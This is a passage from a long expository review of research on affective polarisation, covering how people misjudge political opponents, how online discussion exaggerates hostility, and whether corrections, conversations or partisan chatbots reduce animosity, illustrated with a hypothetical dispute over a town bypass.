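To decide whether a harsh judgement is accurate, people first need to say whom it is about and what would count against it. Törnberg lists observable signs of radicalisation, including refusing to accept opponents as legitimate, taking control of courts or election authorities, and tolerating intimidation and violence. A fair judge would apply the same list to both sides. Researchers can test whether people do this by describing the same act to everyone and randomly varying which party commits it. If people condemn the act only when opponents do it, their judgement depends on the party rather than the conduct.

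Motives are harder to observe than acts, but different motives often lead to different behaviour. If opponents of the bypass are protecting the views from their homes, opposition should be concentrated in the houses that overlook the route, and it should fade if the planners hide the road in a cutting. If people all over Brackwell oppose it equally, that motive doesn't explain most of the opposition.

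*Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* explains that taking part in a conflict usually helps one's own side and harms the other at once, which makes it hard to tell love of one's own group from hatred of the other. Economists and psychologists have therefore designed games in which players can keep their money, spend it to help their own group, or spend it in a way that also costs the other group. *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* used such games with football fans and supporters of political parties. Hate also motivated players, depending on how strong the enmity was, whether they could harm the other group or only withhold help, and whether the conflict concerned morality. The belief that opponents act from hatred is therefore sometimes correct, and games like these can test it without relying on what opponents say about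 themselves.

*Beyond Trolleyology* also compared predictions with actual answers, using moral dilemmas rather than questions about hostility. Liberals and conservatives predicted how typical members of each side would respond, and each side expected its own members to care more about moral rules. The two sides' own responses showed no reliable difference.

An estimate of the other side is more likely to be distorted when it depends on who makes it. The people who disliked the other party most also overestimated its dislike most, and participants in Lees and Cikara's experiment were just as pessimistic about unnamed parties. This isn't conclusive, because a committed activist may have received more abuse than other people and be reporting it accurately. But that abuse would be evidence only about the opponents the activist has met, who may be untypical.

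Even an accurate judgement of a party's leaders may not fit its voters. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* gives the example of Republicans who voted for an anti-abortion candidate. Once elected, the candidate changed the law so that rape victims had to carry pregnancies to term. Democrats might blame those voters bitterly, but blame depends on whether the voters foresaw and wanted this result. Some may not have known what the candidate planned, and most Republicans think abortion should be legal after a rape.

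## How online discussion feeds these errors and turns hostile

Bypass supporters in Brackwell who judge their opponents by the six people who speak at every council meeting could make the same mistake on the town's online forum, where six people can post all day. Readers may also think writers are angrier than they are, and typed replies leave out the small signs of attention that soften disagreement in speech. People who conclude that the town has split into camps may post differently or stop posting, which changes what the next reader sees. Experiments support some of these effects, but the evidence for others is only correlational.

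### A small minority writes much of what people read

Reddit is a large discussion site where most people comment under pseudonyms. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked American adults what share of active Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. A comment counted if software estimated that nine out of ten people would find it hateful, aggressive and disrespectful. Across three studies with 1,090 participants in total, the average guess was about 43%, while the true figure was 3.1%.

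The participants understood the definition. In one of the studies, 185 people sorted 20 real comments into toxic and non-toxic and mostly agreed with the software, yet all but eight guessed too high. The size of the error depends on the definition, though. If a comment counts when at least half of readers would find it severely toxic, 33% of accounts have posted one, and the same guesses would be only 8 to 10 points too high.

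Participants were nearly right about the volume of comments. Accounts that had posted at least one severely toxic comment wrote 33% of all comments on Reddit, including harmless ones, and participants in the first study guessed 38%. Lee and colleagues suggest that people notice roughly how much these accounts write but greatly overestimate how many of them there are.

On these figures, each of those accounts wrote about 16 times as much as each of the others. The way of counting explains some of this, because accounts that post more have more chances to post one toxic comment. If every comment had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being severely toxic, whoever wrote it, an account with 1,000 comments would have about a 10% chance of counting as toxic, and one with ten comments a 0.1% chance. The figures show that prolific accounts dominate Reddit, but not that their comments are more toxic on average.

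It also isn't clear that people learn this error from social media. Participants who spent more time on Reddit were neither more nor less accurate than the rest. People overestimate small shares of almost anything, so some of the gap between 43% and 3% probably has nothing to do with Reddit.

*Americans misperceive the frequency and format of political debate* (Bailey, White and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern. Roughly 1,000 Americans reported whom they had debated with, and another 1,000 predicted their answers.

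| Debates with | Had one | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Family members, in person | 53% | 55% |
| Good friends, in person | 32% | 46% |
| Strangers, online | 20% | 47% |
| Coworkers, online | 4% | 25% |
| Strangers, in person | 4% | 19% |

The predictions were accurate only where the true figure was near half, as we would expect from people who guess towards the middle. But such guesses should still rank more common debates higher, and people thought that debates with strangers online were as common as debates with friends in person, which were much more common. People seem to overestimate how often strangers argue. Those who overestimated it more also felt more hopeless about America's future, though hopelessness may be what makes people imagine more arguments.

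*The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, by Kim, Guess and colleagues, provides better evidence about who writes comments. They collected all 6.5 million Facebook comments on 11,305 articles that 33 news outlets published over 11 days. They then asked a representative sample of Americans to comment on some of the same articles. The real comments were far more toxic. Survey respondents may have been more polite because they were writing for researchers, which would exaggerate the difference. But that wouldn't explain why, within the survey, people who often comment online held more polarised opinions and wrote more toxic comments than everyone else. On Facebook itself, toxic comments generally attracted more likes, so a platform that ranks comments by engagement would show them to more people.

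### Why moderate people may stay silent

Moderates might have sensible reasons to keep quiet online. In *Rational Silence and False Polarization*, Sarkar (2024) models people whose opinions never change and who choose only whether to post and how harshly.

Each person has an opinion *o* between 0 and 1, where anything from 0.5 up counts as support. They choose a harshness *g* from 0, which is silence, to 1, which is something like a threat of violence. They expect the other person in the exchange to post with harshness *h*. A supporter's payoff from posting is:

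payoff = n × o × A × g^(1 − h) + (1 − n) × o × B^h × g − c × g

Here *n* is the share of people on the supporter's own side. The first term is what the supporter gains when the other person is an ally. *A* is greater than 1 because agreement is pleasant, and the exponent means that a harsh ally leaves less for the supporter to add. The second term is the gain when the other person is an opponent. *B* is less than 1, so the harsher the opponent, the less satisfying it is to speak. The last term is what the supporter loses by using harsh language, including through penalties from the platform's moderators. Opponents of the proposal have the same payoff with 1 − *o* in place of *o*.

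The gains grow with *o* but the cost doesn't, so people with strong opinions have more reason to post. Suppose the two sides are equal in size, *A* is 2, *B* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.9. The table shows the harshness that gives each of three supporters the highest payoff. As in Sarkar's simulations, anyone whose *o* is below 0.3 stays silent.

| Supporter's opinion | If they expect mild posts (0.2) | If they expect harsh posts (0.5) |
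|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 (silent) | 0.19 (silent) |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.29 (silent) |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The three supporters' average opinion is 0.73. A reader who sees only the posts will estimate it at 0.8 if the supporters expect a mild discussion and at 0.9 if they expect a harsh one, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Sarkar cites Matthes and colleagues' review of 66 studies as evidence that people's willingness to speak depends on what they think others believe. Those studies tested an older theory, the "spiral of silence", in which people keep quiet because they fear isolation as a minority. The review supports the general idea that people adjust to the opinions around them, but it doesn't show that moderates in particular fall silent, or that they do so because harsh posts make speaking unrewarding.

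### Readers see more outrage and more opinion than writers report

To find out whether readers correctly judge the emotion in posts, researchers have to ask the writers what they felt. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, used software to find tweets about American politics that expressed a lot of outrage or very little. Within 15 minutes they messaged the writers and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. Partisan readers then saw the tweets without the writers' names and rated the same two emotions.

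In three studies with 333 authors and 650 readers, readers rated the authors' outrage about 0.6 points higher than the authors did themselves. Readers did not overestimate happiness in this way. Those who used social media more to follow politics overestimated outrage slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2. *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* (Carriere, 2026) found that a data processing error had duplicated some observations in these studies, but the results held after it was corrected.

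The tweeters' own reports of their feelings may be inaccurate. They had a few minutes to cool down, and they were answering a university's research account. They may also have written more angrily than they felt, since outrage earns approval from allies and attracts likes. In that case, readers understood the tweets correctly and were wrong only about how angry the writers felt. Brady and colleagues think that both writers and readers contribute to the error. Either way, the effect on readers' opinions of their opponents is much the same.

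Two experiments tested how such tweets affect people's view of a whole group. In the first, Brady and colleagues showed 600 people one of two simulated newsfeeds. Both sets of tweets came from people who had reported equal outrage, but one feed contained tweets whose outrage earlier readers had greatly overestimated. People who saw that feed thought the network as a whole was more outraged. In the second experiment, such a feed also made people think the network was more extreme, disliked the other side more and found outrage more acceptable.

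The feed unsurprisingly looked angrier, because the researchers chose tweets that looked angrier than their writers felt. The more informative finding is that readers use single posts to draw conclusions about a group's norms and its dislike of outsiders. These conclusions are close to the meta-perceptions that people already get wrong.

People also misread what kind of statement someone is making. Chang, Cheng and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood*, surveyed over 16,000 Facebook users about public comments on the site. Of these, 9,174 had started an exchange and rated what they had been trying to do, such as state a fact or express an opinion. Another 7,129 had replied to a comment and rated what they thought its writer was trying to do.

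On a five-point scale, writers rated their intention to express an opinion at 3.4 on average, while repliers rated the writers' intention at 3.8. Writers who meant to state a fact used phrases such as "in fact" more often, but these phrases did not make repliers more likely to see a fact. An opponent of the bypass might mention, as plain information, that the bypass in the next valley filled with traffic within ten years, while a supporter reads the remark as one more objection. Naive realism would make such mistakes common, because it leads people to present as fact what others hear as opinion.

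These misreadings were associated with later hostility. Chang and colleagues used software to estimate how a reader would see comments whose writers said they were sharing a fact, not an opinion. When a comment looked one standard deviation more like an opinion, later incivility in the exchange was 0.30 standard deviations higher, after controlling for how uncivil the comment and the first reply already were. Human annotators' labels for a smaller sample showed the same pattern.

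This evidence is correlational, and the two surveys covered different conversations, so no writer and replier were asked about the same comment. The software read the reply along with the comment, so an argumentative reply could have both led it to label the comment an opinion and started the quarrel. The topic may matter too, since a claim presented as fact about immigration attracts more disbelief and abuse than one about recipes.

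### What typing leaves out

When people disagree in person, they hedge, hesitate, nod and say "yes, but". To test what happens without these habits, researchers in the Netherlands had 96 students, mostly strangers to each other, discuss controversial statements in groups of three, both face to face and by text chat, in varying order. A fourth member, secretly working for the researchers, voiced right-wing opinions that the mostly left-wing students tended to reject. Two coders rated how the students responded, and the students rated the conversation.

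| Average rating | Face to face | Text chat |
|---|---|---|
| How far remarks took up the previous one (1 to 3) | 2.52 | 1.63 |
| How plainly people stated their views (1 to 5) | 3.02 | 3.89 |
| How much the group ignored each other (1 to 5) | 1.68 | 2.20 |
| How polite and careful the others seemed (1 to 5) | 4.08 | 3.83 |
| How careful people thought they had been themselves (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.10 |
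| How much the group seemed to agree (1 to 5) | 2.91 | 2.55 |

The coders found no insults in either setting and no reliable difference in how much people disagreed. The students' private opinions didn't end up reliably further apart after chatting either. Yet in the chat they felt more ignored and thought the group agreed less. They also thought others took less care over their words, but reported no change in their own care. They seem to have blamed their partners for bluntness that came from the medium.

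Every group used both media, so the difference between the two columns is experimental evidence about the effect of chatting. The explanation for that effect is less certain. Groups whose remarks connected less felt more ignored (a correlation of −0.76), but the researchers didn't vary the connection between remarks independently of the medium. The participants were Dutch students, 85% of them women, in a small private chat. On a public forum the effect could be larger, because people have less reason to avoid conflict, or smaller, because regular users may expect blunt replies.

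A bypass opponent on Brackwell's forum may therefore type a short, direct answer that would have sounded reasonable in person. Supporters who already suspect the opponent of self-interest can take the bluntness as confirmation, and the opponent won't know why they reply coldly.

### Differing opinions and opposing camps

Noticing disagreement doesn't have to put people off discussion. *A Polarized Discourse* (Koudenburg and Kashima, 2021) distinguishes the belief that opinions on an issue differ widely from the belief that society is breaking up into groups around those opinions. Aldery's residents hold only the first belief, and Brackwell's hold both.

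In three surveys, one in Australia and two in the Netherlands, 1,206 people imagined that an issue such as refugees or carbon emissions came up at a neighbourhood barbecue. They rated how the conversation would go, whether they would avoid the subject and how they would feel about a statement on it.

| What people expected | If they saw wider differences of opinion | If they saw society splitting into camps |
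|---|---|---|
| A harmonious conversation | Less | Less |
| Avoiding the subject | Less, or no difference | More |
| Anger, disgust and contempt | Less | More |

Seeing camps was associated with the negative emotions even when the statement matched the participant's own side. In the last survey, people who saw camps also more often thought that opinions on the issue couldn't change and that they would feel distant from a neighbour who disagreed. People who saw only differences of opinion tended to think the opposite. Those who hold both expectations have little reason to raise the issue with someone who disagrees.

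All these associations were modest. On seven-point scales, a difference of one standard deviation in either belief went with a difference of 0.1 to 0.3 points in most answers. The associations are also correlations, and Koudenburg and Kashima accept that the cause could run the other way, with unpleasant conversations convincing people that society has split.

In an experiment within the last survey, some participants read that the Dutch were divided on an issue, and others read that they mostly agreed. The text slightly increased both beliefs but had no direct effect on how people expected to talk. The surveys also concern an imagined conversation with neighbours, whom participants will meet again, and people have less reason to be tactful with a stranger on a forum.

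Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some people to see especially toxic comments under a Facebook post, and those people then wrote more toxic comments themselves. The experiment used real comments on many issues and a representative sample. Earlier experiments had given mixed results, but most had used invented or edited comments about a single issue and unrepresentative samples. Kim and colleagues couldn't tell whether people copied the tone, got angry or decided that rudeness was normal there.

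Lee and colleagues tested a different consequence by telling some participants how few Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments, while others read about Reddit's history. The first group felt better and saw less moral decline in America, but they were no less cynical about people in general and no more trusting. The study didn't measure how participants behaved online.

### How the steps could form a loop

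If people post according to what they expect from others, and expect what they have seen posted, mistakes can feed themselves. Sarkar's full model repeats a cycle:

1. An organisation, such as a news outlet or a campaign group, sends out a signal about what each side thinks.
2. People use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about the average opinion on each side. They ignore signals too far from what they already believe.
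3. They work out how harsh the discussion will be if opinions are like that, and decide whether to post.
4. Everyone, including the silent, reads the posted opinions and updates again.

A simple version without organisations shows what the loop does by itself. In it, supporters' opinions are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and opponents' opinions mirror them. Everyone correctly believes at first that the average supporter is at 0.75. After each round, people take the average of the posts they saw as the true average. The constants are the same as in the earlier example.

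| Round | Believed average | Harshness people expect | Supporters who post | Average of their posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.42 | 65% | 0.84 |
| Second | 0.84 | 0.49 | 59% | 0.85 |
| After many | 0.86 | 0.51 | 57% | 0.86 |

People now believe that the average supporter is at 0.86, and the posts they see match that belief, so nothing on the forum will correct it. Most of the error appears in the first round, when the most moderate third of supporters stay silent. Later rounds add only a little more and make the error permanent.

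Organisations can push these beliefs further. Sarkar considers two kinds: "participatory" organisations, which want as many people as possible to speak, and "ideological" ones, which want to move the visible average towards one extreme. An ideological organisation does best by portraying both sides as more extreme than they are, which silences the moderates on its own side. If it thinks opponents average 0.4, it does best to signal about 0.2, while a participatory organisation would signal about 0.5.

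In simulations with 100 people, participation stayed high under a participatory organisation, was much lower with no organisation and was lowest under an ideological one. The ideological organisation also left people with the most exaggerated view of the other side. Stricter moderation of everyone's language made matters worse, because moderates had less to gain from posting and were the first to give up. This follows from assuming that moderation makes even mild posts more burdensome. A platform that penalised only abuse might not have this problem.

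The model explains how a forum can give a false picture of opinion, but not why people become hostile. In the earlier table, the supporter at 0.9 chose a harshness of 1.00 when expecting mild posts and only 0.60 when expecting harsh ones. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, toxic comments instead led people to write more toxic ones. Adding their result to the model would strengthen the loop, because harsh posts would drive out moderates and make the remaining people harsher.

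Experiments therefore support the claims that angry-looking posts lead people to believe a group is angry and that toxic comments lead to more toxic comments. Only correlations support the claims that people withdraw when they see camps and that misread facts lead to quarrels. None of these studies followed the same people through the whole cycle.

A different model produces a similar result without any harsh posts. Seckin, Aiyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics*, simulated people who each belong to one of two groups and start with no views about anything else. The simulated people pick up beliefs from each other at random, such as that Alice likes lattes, and adjust their other beliefs to fit. If Alice seems to belong to the other group, a person may come to associate lattes with that group and dislike them.

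After many exchanges, the simulated people shared a stereotype about which group likes lattes, though neither group did at first. Almost everyone also liked members of their own group and disliked the rest. This happened only when people influenced each other strongly enough and tried to make their beliefs fit together. It did not require disagreement about any issue or separate social circles. Two very different models can produce mutual dislike or a false picture of opponents, so either result in a model is weak evidence that real forums work the same way.

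### Are the hostile people hostile everywhere?

The political scientists Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen doubt that online discussion changes people much. They argue that people who are hostile online are hostile offline too, and that the internet makes them easier to see. They argue against the mismatch hypothesis, which holds that human psychology suits face-to-face life and misfires online, so that people who are pleasant in person become nasty behind a screen. *Morality in the anthropocene* discusses this debate.

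*Social media users experience more political hostility*, a cross-country survey, supports this account. It found that the same people, those with a strong drive for status, were hostile both online and face to face. Online hostility was also worse in less equal and less democratic countries, which suggests that its causes lie partly outside the platforms. However, the survey is descriptive and relies on self-reports, and people who are ruder online than in person may not notice or admit it.

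Even if Bor and Petersen are right, visibility alone can distort people's picture of the other side. Suppose that 50 of Brackwell's 10,000 adults are abusive about the bypass, both online and in person. If each of them argues with ten people a month in person, at most 500 adults, or 5%, hear any abuse. If each posts one abusive comment on a forum that the whole town reads, every adult sees all 50 comments. The 50 people are equally abusive in both cases, but only the forum makes such people seem common to everyone.

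Their account also doesn't undermine the evidence about misreading, which doesn't depend on people becoming nastier online. The Dutch students felt ignored in chats that contained no insults, and the readers Brady and colleagues studied overestimated the outrage of people who may have been no angrier than they would have been in person.

It does threaten the claim that online discussion makes ordinary people hostile. The experiment by Kim and colleagues is the best evidence for that claim, since people who saw toxic comments wrote more toxic comments than similar people who didn't. But a rude remark at a council meeting might also provoke rude replies, and the experiment had no face-to-face comparison. It shows that hostility spreads online, but not whether it spreads more easily there than elsewhere.

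Petersen's later work suggests that online hostility does not come only from people who are hostile everywhere. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, followed hostility on Twitter through the American election year of 2020 and found that offline events drove every major shift in it. Users in the most hostile and like-minded networks magnified these shifts, as we would expect if a hostile minority is responsible for most of the hostility. But divisive events also drew in users who had shown no disposition to hostility.

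Brackwell could check some of this itself. If Bor and Petersen are right, the residents who are abusive on the forum should be those their neighbours already know as abusive at council meetings. If neighbours describe many of them as mild, then the forum, or whatever happened in the town that month, has changed how they behave.

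## Whether correcting misperceptions reduces hostility

If a few people posting abuse have given Brackwell's two camps a false picture of each other, the council could send out a leaflet correcting it. The leaflet might give supporters of the bypass the real share of opponents who only want to protect the views from their own homes. If supporters dislike opponents because of the false picture, the leaflet should reduce that dislike.

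How much less depends on how closely the dislike follows the belief. Suppose a supporter's dislike, on a scale from 0 to 100, obeys this rule:

dislike = 40 + b × (percentage of opponents the supporter thinks are selfish)

A supporter who thinks that 70% are selfish, and learns that the true figure is 20%, corrects an error of 50 points. If b is 0.4, dislike falls from 68 to 48. If b is 0.05, it falls only from 43.5 to 41, a change too small for anyone in the town to notice. Closing a large perception gap may therefore do little good. The leaflet will also fail if supporters don't believe it or soon forget it, or if their dislike caused the belief.

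A correction can make people's beliefs about the other side more accurate without making their feelings warmer, and warmer feelings don't necessarily change how people behave. Most experiments measure only one or two of these outcomes.

### Showing people the real figures

In a typical correction experiment, people estimate something about the other party and then see the survey's answer. Ahler and Sood corrected Americans' guesses about who belongs to each party, such as the share of Democrats who are gay. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* reports that this reduced hostility.

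Lees and Cikara corrected people's beliefs about what the other side thinks of their side. According to AllSides' *Reducing Polarization*, people who learned how wrong their guesses were felt less resentment. Lees and Cikara expect such corrections to work especially well, because wrongly thinking a friend is angry with you affects a friendship much more than being wrong about the friend's favourite colour.

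Mernyk and colleagues, in *Correcting Inaccurate Metaperceptions Reduces Americans’ Support for Partisan Violence*, proposed that people support violence against the other party partly because they greatly overestimate how much the other party supports it. In surveys and experiments with 4,741 people, those who learned the real figures expressed less support for violence. Only people whose guesses had been far off changed, as we would expect if the correction works by changing what people believe about the other party. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes a similar result in Israel, where Jewish and Arab citizens became more opposed to violence after learning that the other group largely opposed it.

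People can also be wrong about their own side. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* summarises work by You and Lee, who found that partisans think their own party expects more hatred of opponents than most members want to feel. Correcting this belief reduced affective polarisation and support for violence.

Markant, Sah and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, tested whether the way figures are shown to people changes their effect. In March 2025, 239 Democrats and 244 Republicans estimated the other party's support for ten actions, four violent and six undemocratic, on a scale from 0 to 100. Democrats overestimated it by more than 40 points on average and Republicans by about 25 to 32. Participants then saw charts with different amounts of information and rated their own support for the same actions. The table shows how much lower their ratings were than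 those of a control group who saw only their own guesses.

| What the chart showed about the other party | Own support for violence | Own support for undemocratic practices |
|---|---|---|
| The average | −2.6 | −3.1 |
| The average and a bar covering 75% of answers | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| The average and a dot for every person's answer | −4.3 | −5.7 |

The dots probably did best because they showed people that extremists exist but are rare. Each bar ran from zero to a fairly high number, so a reader could easily think answers were spread evenly along it.

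These figures come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between questions. A simpler comparison of the four groups found no significant overall difference, so the evidence for any effect is fairly weak. The corrections also didn't increase the share of people who rejected violence completely, which was between 40% and 48% in every group. They only lowered the ratings of people who had some sympathy for violence.

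Beliefs moved much further than attitudes. When participants later recalled the other party's average support for undemocratic practices, their answers were 38 points lower than their original guesses and almost exactly right. Their own support was only 2 to 6 points below the control group's. Under the leaflet's rule, these figures give a b of about 0.1, compared with about 0.2 for violence.

People who had made the biggest errors also trusted the data least, which means that corrections are least convincing to the people who most need them. Their distrust was sensible up to a point, because a figure that contradicts everything you have seen may well be wrong, and participants learned little about where the data came from.

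### Twenty-five treatments compared

Comparing separate experiments is difficult because they use different questions and different participants. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, avoided this problem by testing all 25 treatments at once on 32,059 Americans. The team chose the treatments from 252 ideas that researchers and campaigners had submitted. Each participant got one treatment or none, and then answered questions scored from 0 to 100.

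| Outcome | Average without treatment | Largest reduction | Treatment that achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animosity towards the other party | 68.1 | 10.5 | A video of people with opposed politics getting on well |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 5.8 | Correcting beliefs about the other party's support for them |
| Support for violence | 10.8 | 2.8 | A video of people learning that the other side is less extreme and less contemptuous than they thought |

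Corrections reduced support for undemocratic practices and violence more than they reduced animosity. Learning from a chatbot how close the parties are on policy lowered participants' animosity by only 3.3 points, less than a third of the effect of the video of people getting on well, which contained no statistics. If mistaken beliefs about policy were a main cause of dislike, correcting them should have reduced it more.

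The video about extremeness and contempt also reduced animosity more than most treatments. But it showed likeable Democrats and Republicans being pleasantly surprised, so some of its effect may have come from the people in it.

Voelkel and colleagues did observe some behaviour, by giving each participant 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party. Untreated participants gave away 17.6 cents, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents on average. Treatments that improved people's feelings also tended to make them more generous (a correlation of 0.83), so the warmer ratings were more than polite answers. The stakes were tiny, though, and giving a stranger about two more cents in a survey isn't much like listening to one at a council meeting.

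Treatments that reduced animosity did not reliably improve democratic attitudes. Across the 25 treatments, the effect on animosity correlated at only 0.25 with the effect on support for undemocratic practices and at −0.02 with the effect on support for violence. Researchers who forecast the results had expected about 0.46 for both. Some treatments did harm. In one, people learned that the average opponent would not accept disasters, such as many deaths from Covid-19, to win an election. They then disliked the other party less but became more willing to support undemocratic acts by their own.

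Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 participants again about two weeks later. The treatments that had worked at first kept about 32% of their effect on animosity, 53% on support for violence and only 7% on support for undemocratic practices, the outcome on which corrections had done best.

### Talking to a real opponent

Conversation can also correct misperceptions, and hearing directly from an opponent may be harder to dismiss than a chart. In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, de Jong (2024) paired 582 Labour and Conservative voters for ten-minute anonymous text chats about immigration or redistribution. Nobody moderated the chats, and each person could see the other's party and opinion throughout. Half of the participants answered questions about the other party's voters before chatting, and half answered them afterwards.

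On an 11-point scale, people who had already chatted felt 1.2 points more sympathy for the other party's voters than people who had not yet chatted, and were 1.2 points more willing to discuss politics with those voters. Their opinions on the issue had not measurably changed. Two to three weeks later the gain in sympathy had disappeared, but people were still half a point more willing to discuss politics with the other side. This later comparison is less reliable, because both groups had chatted by then and other political events could have affected the answers.

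The gain in sympathy shrank by about 0.3 points for every step that separated the partners on a five-point opinion scale, and seemed to vanish when they were more than two or three steps apart. De Jong also read the chats and found that partners expressed only agreement in 49%, disagreed but looked for common ground in 27%, and only disagreed in 24%. Sympathy rose in the first two kinds of chat but not in the third. Willingness to talk again, however, rose by about the same amount whether or not partners disagreed.

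About 18% of participants wrote, without being prompted, that the chat had corrected their picture of the other side. They had expected an extremist or a quarrel. Sympathy rose more among these people, and only 7% of them had been in a chat with only disagreement, compared with 27% of the others. They seem to have learned that someone on the other side agreed with them, but little about the opponents who don't.

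Some of what people learned may have been false. When Conservatives knew that their partner would see their opinion, they stated one about 0.4 points more moderate on the five-point scale than the one they had given privately a few days earlier. De Jong suspects that they wanted to avoid an argument. Their Labour partners may have warmed to them partly because they seemed more moderate than they were.

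The topic of conversation also mattered in experiments in the United States. Santoro and Broockman found that Democrats and Republicans became less polarised after describing their perfect day to each other, but not after debating their disagreements. The benefit had gone within three months.

### Talking to a chatbot that speaks for the other side

Most people avoid conversations with political opponents. In the first experiment of *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, 608 American partisans chose repeatedly between a three-minute chat about immigration with an opponent and some time thinking about their own death. The researchers adjusted that time until each participant found the two options equally unpleasant. A chat with a human opponent was as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, and a chat with an AI chatbot playing an opponent was as unpleasant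 as 5.1 minutes.

In the next experiment, 500 Democrats and Republicans talked for ten minutes about environmental policy with a chatbot instructed to answer as a typical member of the other party. Participants estimated the other party's views before and after. Their estimates became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and their feelings towards the other party warmed by 4.3 points out of 100.

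The chatbots had this effect even though they were more extreme than the people they represented. On the same scale, real Republicans scored 3.73 for support of green products, and the Republican chatbot scored 3.08. Democrats' estimates of Republican support had been even further from the real score, so moving towards the chatbot's position made them more accurate.

Suppose that in Brackwell 30% of opponents want no new roads anywhere, and a chatbot gives the impression that 60% do. A supporter who had guessed 90% and moves halfway towards the chatbot's figure now says 75%, so the error falls from 60 points to 45. A supporter who had guessed 35% and also moves halfway now says 47.5%, so the error grows from 5 points to 17.5. A biased source therefore helps people who are wrong in the same direction by a larger amount, but misleads people who were nearly right.

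Republicans also became slightly more accurate about Democrats, even though their average estimate started closer to the truth than the Democratic chatbot was. Individual Republicans may have made large errors in both directions that cancelled out in the average, and a chatbot could still reduce those errors. This experiment had no control group, so some people may have become more accurate because they thought harder the second time.

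The effect on feelings was tested against proper controls. Democrats who had talked with a Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 both for those who had argued with a chatbot about cats and dogs and for those who had played Space Invaders. A five-minute version also affected behaviour. Afterwards, participants chose between a real conversation with an opponent and three minutes of thinking about death, and had to do what they chose. Of 1,069 partisans, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

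In a further experiment with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute chat immediately raised warmth by 9.8 points, but a week later the increase was only 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from zero. A different analysis, based on ranking the participants, suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained.

Better information probably explains only part of the added warmth, although the researchers lean towards that explanation. When a language model rated all 4,012 conversations, the political chatbots differed from the others mainly in how much they contradicted stereotypes, and less in how friendly they were. But in the experiment that measured accuracy, people whose estimates ended one point more accurate also ended only about 2.5 points warmer. The average gain of 0.39 in accuracy would therefore account for about 1 of the 4.3 points of added warmth, even if the whole link were causal. The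 other 3 points could have come from a civil conversation with a chatbot that claimed to be a Republican.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) gave 1,983 Americans a chatbot that claimed to belong to either their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had picked. The table compares three of the groups with the fourth, whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. Affective polarisation here means how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, which averaged 47.5 points beforehand.

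| Chatbot | Affective polarisation (0 to 100) | Satisfaction with the chat (1 to 5) | Willingness to talk again (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreeing | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agreeing | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagreeing | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

The figures in the first row are a misleading measure of hostility, because people who met a dissenter from their own party mostly became cooler towards their own party and hardly any warmer towards the other. The effect in the last row disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly recognised the chatbot's opinion. Agreement from an opponent did reliably warm people, as in de Jong's chats.

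It also made the two parties seem about 10 points closer on the issue. But the chatbot had instructions to agree with participants whatever they thought, so this shift doesn't show that their perceptions became more accurate. A participant with an unusual opinion could have come away with a false idea of the other party. At least four weeks later, nearly every effect had disappeared.

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans either debate with an AI or write an essay, in two sessions two weeks apart. Some defended their own view and others had to defend the opposite one. People who defended their own view against the AI warmed to the other party about a fifth of a standard deviation more than those who had to defend the opposite view. Defending the opposite view went better when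 the AI was cooperative than when it was combative. Overall, debating with the AI did no better than writing an essay, but only 58 people wrote essays, too few to detect a modest difference. People who defended their own view against the AI also lost some support for democratic norms, compared with those who defended it in an essay.

### Why corrections fail or fade

*Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman, 2023) found that corrections stopped working when participants also received competing information, such as a reminder that surveys are uncertain. People outside a laboratory always encounter competing information. For example, Brackwell's supporters would read the leaflet once but see competing claims on the forum every day.

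Dias and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective*. In experiments with 2,846 people, they changed Americans' beliefs about the other party's membership, policies and support for undemocratic practices, but participants' animosity and their own support for violence and undemocratic practices did not consistently change. They also judged the evidence from 67 earlier statistical tests to be weak, and found that people's perceptions of the other party vary so much within a month that the variation would be larger than the effect of most corrections.

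This conflicts with the results of Ahler and Sood and of Mernyk and colleagues. It conflicts less clearly with those of Voelkel and colleagues, whose effects were small enough for an ordinary experiment to miss. Animosity ratings in their control group had a standard deviation of about 20, so an experiment comparing two groups of 500 people would find a statistically significant result for a true difference of 3.3 points only about seven times in ten. An experiment that tests several corrections on several outcomes will probably miss some effects even if they are all real.

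Participants may also guess which answers the researchers hope for and give them, then forget that guess by the follow-up. For this reason, Kim, Seckin and colleagues treat their immediate results as upper limits on lasting change.

### Whether dislike comes first

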